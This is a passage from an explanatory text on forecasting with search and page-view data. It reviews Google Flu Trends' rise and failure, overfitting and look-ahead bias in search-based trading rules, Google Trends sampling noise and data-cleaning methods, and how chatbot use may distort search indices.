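The model was right in 94% of cases, but adding page views did not make it more accurate. In every row of the table, both probabilities are on the same side of 50%, so page views never change the predicted winner. Page views could still help identify challengers with a real chance if the probabilities are correct, but Salem and Stephany calculated them from the same elections they used to build the model.

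Salem and Stephany then made a real forecast. On 3 November 2020, election day, they predicted that Democrats would win 16 of the 35 Senate races and Republicans 19. The result was 15 and 20, but the totals were this close partly because some mistakes cancelled out. They expected the Democrat Theresa Greenfield to win in Iowa and the Republican Kelly Loeffler to win in Georgia, and both lost. At least one more prediction must have been wrong, because those two mistakes alone would have left the totals correct. Assuming that no seat would change party gets five races wrong, so the forecast beat that baseline by at most two races, if at all.

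The mistake in Iowa did not really come from Wikipedia data. Greenfield had no article until late in the campaign because of a dispute among the site's editors, so Salem and Stephany relied on other evidence, including Google Trends. Nearly 15% of the candidates in their earlier study had no article at all.

### Adding searches to the polls

On the day of the 2012 election, Harvard Magazine's *Q&A with Harvard's Seth Stephens-Davidowitz on Google for voting patterns* (2012) reported that analyzing millions of searches would be enough to name the winner. Reuell's *How Google sees the race* (2012) quotes Stephens-Davidowitz making the more cautious claim that search data can complement polls.

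His own results support the cautious version. In the 31 Senate races he examined from 2010, the rise in "vote" searches predicted where Democrats would do better than Silver's final forecasts, which relied heavily on polls. Where the share of such searches had risen by half, the Democrat did about 2 points better relative to Silver's forecast than in a state where the share had not changed. The same searches did not help predict errors in Silver's forecasts for the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections.

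He attributes the difference to turnout varying far more in midterms, which gives a pollster more to gain from knowing who will vote. The correction also works only if occasional voters lean Democratic, as they did then. If they lean Republican, or split evenly, a forecaster could read the rise in turnout correctly and still adjust the polls in the wrong direction.

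## Why do models that fitted the past fail later?

From 2008 to 2015, Google ran a service called Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu symptoms. It was the best-known success of search data before it became the best-known failure. Economic and election models can fail for the same reasons, but flu is easier to study because researchers can check the estimates against official figures every week to see when they went wrong and by how much.

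### How Google chose the flu queries

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects doctors' reports on the percentage of visits by patients with flu-like symptoms. When Flu Trends began, these figures took one to two weeks to appear. Google wanted to estimate the same percentage within about a day.

Google's engineers started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common American search queries, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. They divided each count by all searches in the same place and week, then checked how closely each query's share had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. That meant fitting 450 million small models. A program ranked the queries by their correlation with the CDC figures, and the top 45 together gave the best estimates. The final equation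 was

logit(share of doctor visits) = α × logit(share of searches) + error

where the searches are those for any of the 45 queries, α is a fixed weight, and logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). On this scale, doubling a small percentage is about the same step wherever it starts. Going from 1% to 2% is a step of 0.70, and going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71.

The estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007, which Google had used to build the model. For 42 later weeks that Google had held back, the correlation was 0.97.

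This was a proper out-of-sample test, but the held-back weeks came from another ordinary winter flu season. The 100 best-matching queries included "high school basketball", because basketball season coincides with flu season. It did not make the final 45, but it shows why the test was weak. A query that peaks every winter will match the flu in a held-back winter about as well as in the winters used to choose it.

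### The 2009 pandemic

Swine flu reached the United States in the spring of 2009, when there is normally little flu. From March to August, the correlation between Google's flu estimates and the CDC's figures fell to 0.29. It recovered to 0.92 in the autumn, but the estimates were much too low, and their root mean squared error was 2.3 percentage points, up from 0.6 before the pandemic. A correlation can be high even when every estimate is too low, because it measures only how closely two series rise and fall together.

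Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, traced much of the problem to the choice of queries. Nearly half of the searches in the original model were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. These searches had followed flu closely in earlier winters, but in 2009 people made fewer of them than the number of flu cases would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the CDC's figures.

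Google launched a new version of Flu Trends in September 2009 with about 160 queries, most of them about flu symptoms. Its estimates for that spring and summer had a correlation of 0.95 with the CDC's figures, but Google had built it using data from those months. The comparison also left out two weeks around the start of May, when news coverage was heaviest. Health officials could not have left out those weeks at the time, and that was probably when they most wanted an estimate.

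### Two years of overestimates

Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. It was more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues offer two explanations.

One explanation for the errors of Google Flu Trends is that Google had 50 million queries to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some queries would fit without having anything to do with flu. "The Parable of Google Flu" calls the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". This explains the 2009 failure better than the later overestimates, which came after Google had replaced most of the queries.

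A second reason is that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Suppose 1,000 people with flu each search for "flu" once, and new suggestions lead half of them to search for a treatment as well. There are now 1,500 flu-related searches, and a model based on one search per patient will estimate 1,500 patients.

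Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors in Google's flu estimates. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the list of queries it used. Alarming news in the winter of 2012–13, a more common explanation, may have contributed by making healthy people look up the flu, but it can't explain errors that began in 2011.

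The errors were also easy to predict. If Google's estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next. A simple model using only past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% lower than Flu Trends, and combining the two gave an error 52% lower than Flu Trends alone. So searches contained useful information about flu, but Google was not using the official figures to correct its estimates.

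### Adding the official figures

Stefansen (2014) explains in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that Google had retrained the model at most once a year and left it unchanged during the flu season. For the 2014–15 season, Google launched a version that used the CDC's figures as they arrived. In August 2015, it stopped publishing estimates and offered the search data to research groups and the CDC instead (Google, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends*, 2015).

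Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics had judged the service by the wrong standard, since Google had always described it as a supplement to official figures. They corrected each of Google's archived estimates using the CDC's figures and Google's own estimates from the previous three weeks. For example, if Google's estimates had been about 50% too high for three weeks, the correction would lower the next one.

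This reduced the mean squared error by 44% on average, excluding the 2012–13 season. In that season it fell by 89%, from 5.75 to 0.62. Most of the error that made Flu Trends notorious could therefore have been avoided with data available at the time.

Kandula and Shaman also forecast flu one to four weeks ahead, with and without the corrected search estimates. Including the estimates lowered the mean squared error by 10% for forecasts one week ahead and by 19% to 25% for forecasts two to four weeks ahead. The gain is larger for longer forecasts because the estimates add one more week of data, which turns a four-week forecast into a three-week one.

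Their claim that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first figures is less convincing. They give two sets of errors for those first figures, one about twice as large as the other. If the smaller set is right, the CDC's first figures were more accurate than the corrected estimates in four of the five seasons.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) presents a model, ARGO, that combines official figures for past flu levels with the seasonal pattern and individual search queries. Every week, ARGO recalculates all its weights using only the previous two years of data. If people start searching more often for each case of flu, the model gradually gives those searches less weight. ARGO was significantly more accurate than the last version of Flu Trends, although it used only the coarser search data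 that Google makes public.

### Fifty useless queries in a thousand

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 queries that have nothing to do with unemployment and keeps those with a statistically significant correlation at the 5% level. At that level, an irrelevant query has a 5% chance of passing, so the researcher should expect to keep

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

useless queries. If the list also contains ten queries that really do follow unemployment, and eight of them pass, the researcher ends up with 58 queries, of which 86% are useless.

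Testing the 58 queries on new data would remove most of the 50 useless ones. Only two or three of those would pass again (50 × 0.05 = 2.5), along with about six of the eight useful queries. A stricter threshold also helps, but not enough if the list is very long. With 50 million irrelevant queries and a threshold of one in a million, 50 would still pass, about as many as Google used for its first flu model.

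The problem is worse in practice than this calculation suggests, because the calculation assumes that each week is independent of the last. Two series that both rise for ten years, or both peak every winter, will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. Scott and Varian's Bayesian method reduces this problem.

In *Aggregating Google Trends*, France and Shi (2017) used monthly American shopping searches for 100 leading brands, such as Nike, Ford and Starbucks, to estimate unemployment and other economic statistics. Their results show the effect of including too many searches in a model. The table shows the average error for unemployment, as a percentage of the unemployment rate, when they fitted each model to 60 months of data and then estimated the next month.

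| Model | Error in the 60 months | Error in the next month |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's rate only | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| With all 100 brands | 0.14 | 24.43 |
| With brands added one at a time while the fit improves | 0.26 | 2.94 |
| With a limit on the total size of the weights | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| With the brands combined into one series | 0.94 | 1.24 |

The model with all 100 brands matched the past almost perfectly, but its predictions were far off a month later. If the true unemployment rate was 5%, it missed by an average of about 1.2 percentage points, while the baseline missed by less than 0.1. A model that picked the brands one at a time still had twice the baseline's error.

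The last model in the table uses principal component analysis, which combines many series into one that captures as much of their shared movement as possible. A coincidence that affects only one brand has little influence on the combined series, and the regression needs to estimate only one extra weight. The model's error was 9% lower than the baseline's. But when France and Shi fitted the same model to 90 months instead of 60, its error was 11% higher than the baseline's, so combining the brands prevented very large errors but didn't reliably improve the estimate.

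*Compressing Search with Language Models* (2024) extends the idea of combining queries to more than ten million different queries about vehicles, which it uses to estimate weekly American car sales. A language model converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so two ways of asking about the same truck get similar numbers. The researchers then combine these lists instead of choosing individual queries. Their estimates accounted for 75% of the variation in sales, compared with 58% for estimates based on categories of searches.

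The car model uses no past sales or seasonal pattern, so it shows that searches contain a lot of information about car sales, but not how much they would add to a forecast based on last month's figure. Google Trends doesn't provide millions of separate queries in this form, so most researchers could not use the method.

### A trading rule based on "debt"

Financial markets offer even more opportunities to find a coincidence. In 2013, Preis, Moat and Stanley published a trading rule based on how often people searched for "debt". The idea was that worried investors look for information and then sell.

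Each week, the rule compares searches for "debt" with their average over the previous few weeks:

change = this week's searches − average of the previous weeks

The trader bets that the Dow Jones index of American shares will fall the following week if the change is positive, and rise if it is negative. For example, if the search index was 38, 40 and 42 in the previous three weeks and is 46 this week, the change is 46 − 40 = 6, so the trader bets on a fall.

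The rule made a profit of 326% on past data from 2004 to 2011, compared with 16% for buying shares in 2004 and holding them until 2011.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, tested whether the word "debt" had anything to do with it. They applied a similar rule to a fund that follows the 500 largest American companies, using searches for 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games. They measured success by the t-statistic:

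t = (average weekly return ÷ standard deviation of weekly returns) × √(number of weeks)

If a rule returns an average of 0.3% a week over 400 weeks, with a weekly standard deviation of 2.5%, its t-statistic is (0.3 ÷ 2.5) × √400 = 2.4. A useless rule has about a 5% chance of having a t-statistic above 1.95 or below −1.95, so about 20 of the 400 terms should do so by chance.

In the original study, "debt" scored 2.3 and "color" scored 2.2. In the new test, "bone cancer" and the Shelby GT 500, a classic car, each scored 2.4, and Moon Patrol, a 1980s arcade game, scored 2.7. The best financial words, "investment" and "Nasdaq", scored 2.0. "Debt" was not among the top three financial words, but the new test used a different fund and a slightly different rule.

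There is no statistical reason to trust the score for "debt" more than the score for Moon Patrol. The "debt" score seems more meaningful because it is easy to explain why worried investors would search for that word.

The original study also left out trading costs. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed calculate that even a fee of 0.02% per trade would reduce performance by about 20% over eight years, because the rule trades so often.

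In a more careful test, none of their four sets of words predicted the market significantly. But they don't conclude that searches are useless to investors, and they report that other search terms, applied to suitable investments, made money after fees. They don't name the terms or investments. The details were in an internal report of Encelade Capital, an investment firm where Challet worked, so readers cannot check whether hindsight influenced the choice.

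CNNMoney (2013) reported that Preis warned that words like "debt" might no longer predict the market and that the rule would need new words. That may be right, since investors' worries change and a published rule may stop working once others use it. But if someone can replace the word whenever it stops working, the rule is almost impossible to prove wrong. A fair test would have to fix the method for choosing new words in advance and test that method along with the rule.

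### Choosing queries after the event

Preis, Moat and Stanley took financial words from editions of the *Financial Times* published between August 2004 and June 2011, then tested them on the market from 2004 onwards. Each simulated trade used only earlier search volumes, but the choice of words used information from the future, which is a form of look-ahead. Someone choosing words in 2004 would have had much less reason to pick "debt" than someone choosing in 2011, after newspapers had spent years writing about it because of the financial crisis.

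Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed avoided this by using search terms for illnesses, cars and games that people already knew before 2004. They also point out that Google updated its Trends data only every few months until August 2008, so the data were not reliably available before then. Nobody could have followed the rule as described during more than half of the test period.

Choosing a rule after the results are known is especially misleading for elections, because there are so few to test it on. A researcher who tries 64 independent rules, each no better than a coin flip, on six presidential elections should expect one of them to match all six winners by chance, and that rule would still have only a one in two chance of picking the next winner.

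Look-ahead can also come from a coding mistake, such as matching this week's trade with next week's searches. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed suggest replacing the search data with random numbers and rerunning the test. If the trading rule still makes money, the program probably contains an error. This check would not catch a badly chosen list of words, because replacing the search data also removes the effect of that choice.

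One way to avoid hindsight is to choose queries from a record of what people were searching for at the time. Google's Trending Now page lists searches that are rising quickly, but Google keeps the list for only seven days. Urman and colleagues have saved it every day since November 2024, for 125 countries. By early January 2026 their archive held more than 7.6 million rises in searches, each with a start time and a rough number of searches. A researcher could use it to choose queries for October 2025 without including any that became popular in November. But the archive contains only searches that rose suddenly, so it would miss, for example, a slow increase in searches for unemployment benefits.

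### The past values change

Even if a researcher chooses the queries well, Google Trends may later return different numbers for them. Google draws a new sample of searches every day at midnight UTC, so two people who download the same graph on different days can get different values for the same week in 2015.

Differences between Google's samples are proportionally largest for rare searches and small places. If a sample includes k searches for a term, random variation typically changes that number by about √k. That is 100 searches, or 1%, when the sample includes 10,000, but 5 searches, or 20%, when it includes 25. A forecaster in a small state could see searches for unemployment benefits rise by a fifth just because Google drew a different sample.

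Until the end of 2012, Google Trends published decimal values with a margin of error, according to Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed. It then switched to whole numbers from 0 to 100 without the margin. Rounding hides small differences between samples, but it also removes small changes in what people were searching for.

Google has also changed how it collects the data and assigns searches to places, in 2011, 2016 and 2022 according to Djorno and colleagues. Because of the 2011 change, Stephens-Davidowitz had to leave four states out of his study of turnout. Reported search volumes were higher after the January 2022 change, so a model that compares 2021 with 2022 could show a rise in interest that is due only to the new method.

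Google Trends seems to have changed again in early 2024, without an announcement. Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded data on the same 161 flu-related queries for 52 places. The share of values that were zero rose from 64% on 11 February to 84% two weeks later and 87% by 21 April. They describe this as a 40% increase in the number of zeros, though their percentages give 36%. Because the share of values above zero fell from 36% to 13%, someone who had built a model in January and downloaded the data again in April would have lost almost two-thirds of the nonzero values it relied on.

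People outside Google can also change the data. Lazer and colleagues warn that the more attention a measure gets, the more reason people have to manipulate it. Political campaigns have done this on Twitter to make their candidates appear popular. They could try the same with Google searches if journalists treated the index as a poll, although Google makes this harder by excluding repeated searches by the same person.

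### Cleaning the data

The simplest way to reduce sampling noise is to average several downloads of the same data. Averaging n independent samples divides the noise by √n, so 16 downloads would reduce a typical error of 20% to 5%. But Google saves each result for 24 hours and returns the same numbers to anyone who repeats the request, so collecting 16 samples takes 16 days. That is fine for studying past years but too slow for estimating this week's unemployment claims, which the government publishes the following Thursday.

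Djorno and colleagues developed a method that can work with a single download. It has three steps:

1. They pool rare queries that rise and fall together, so that fewer values are zero.
2. They smooth each series to remove random jumps, using only data from earlier weeks and the current one.
3. They remove long-term trends, which may come from a change in Google's method or in the words people use.

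In Tennessee, for example, "cold virus" had a value of zero in 96% of weeks, "high fever" in 63% and "symptoms of pneumonia" in 86%. A single request for all three terms combined returned zero in only 40% of weeks. Downloading the terms separately and adding their values left 60% of weeks at zero, because Google had already replaced small values with zeros.

The smoothing step draws a curve that minimizes

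sum of squared distances from the data + λ × total curvature

The smoothing parameter λ must be large enough to keep the curve from following every random jump, but small enough to preserve real peaks. Djorno and colleagues fit the curve to a window of recent weeks, keep only its value for the latest week, and then move the window forward, so no week's value depends on data from later weeks.

The method was tested by forecasting American flu hospitalizations one week ahead, from October 2022 to April 2024. The table shows the mean squared error divided by that of a model that used only past hospitalizations, so that model has a value of 1. The state column is an average.

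| Search data in the model | United States | States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Pooled | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pooled and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Pooled, smoothed and without trends | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data increased forecast error by 54% nationally. Cleaned search data reduced it by 58% nationally and 24% in the states, and improved forecasts in 88% of states. Most of the national improvement came from pooling.

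The 58% is a reduction in squared error, which means root mean squared error is 35% lower (1 − √0.42 = 0.35). The national result is also uncertain because it comes from only 80 weeks. The difference in average error between the models with and without searches was not significant in one test (p = 0.37) and only just significant at the 5% level in another (p = 0.044). The evidence from the states is much stronger because it combines about 4,000 forecasts.

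The choice of queries may also involve some look-ahead. Many came from Google's lists of related searches for the whole period since 2004, which included at least part of the test period. The lists may therefore have included queries that became common only during the seasons being forecast.

Each cleaning step has a drawback. Pooling makes it harder to tell which search caused a change, and the program sometimes groups queries with unrelated meanings because they happened to move together. Smoothing can delay the response to a real jump. If searches are at 10 for two weeks and then reach 40, a three-week average gives only 20. The curves that Djorno and colleagues use are meant to reduce this delay, but any method that removes sudden changes needs a rule for which ones count as noise. In March 2020, a forecaster who treated the first rise in searches for unemployment benefits as noise would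 have lost much of the advantage of using searches.

Cleaning also can't restore searches that people never made. Djorno and colleagues note that data are poor where fewer people use the internet, whatever the method. If people begin to search for a different reason, even a perfectly smooth series will give the wrong estimate.

### Questions that go to chatbots

People can now ask a chatbot many of the questions they used to type into Google, and Google Trends doesn't count questions asked there. Because the index measures each term's share of searches, the effect on a model depends on which questions move to chatbots.

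Suppose people in a state make a million Google searches a week, including 2,000 (0.2%) about how to file for unemployment benefits. If 10% of searches on every topic move to chatbots, that share stays the same. But if 30% of the searches about benefits move and only 10% of the rest, Google receives 1,400 searches about benefits and 898,200 others. The share falls by 22%, to 0.156%, although just as many people want to file. A model fitted to earlier years would then underestimate the number of claims.

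The move to chatbots could also change who still searches on Google. If younger workers switch first, searches about benefits will increasingly come from older workers, and the index could miss layoffs in industries that employ mostly young people.

AI-written answers on Google's results page may also change how often people search. Someone who gets a full answer to "how to file for unemployment" may not need to search again for the state's website or the list of required documents. Other people may search more because the answer mentions a benefit they had not heard of. Lazer and colleagues suspect that search suggestions and diagnoses distorted Flu Trends in a similar way, but AI answers could either raise or lower search volume.

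A model like ARGO can adjust to a gradual move to chatbots because it relearns its weights from the latest two years of data. A sudden change would be harder to handle. If, within a single month, Google began showing AI answers for most questions about benefits, nearly all the data in the two-year window would still reflect old search habits.

The tests described so far provide little evidence on whether chatbots have made search data less useful for forecasting. Niesert and colleagues' data on consumer confidence end in 2016, and the flu forecasts by Djorno and colleagues end in April 2024. The Chicago Fed's test of its unemployment model runs to March 2026, but it doesn't separate the contribution of searches from that of the other data. To measure the effect, researchers would need to run the same model with and without searches, then check whether adding searches helps less than it did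 before people began using chatbots.
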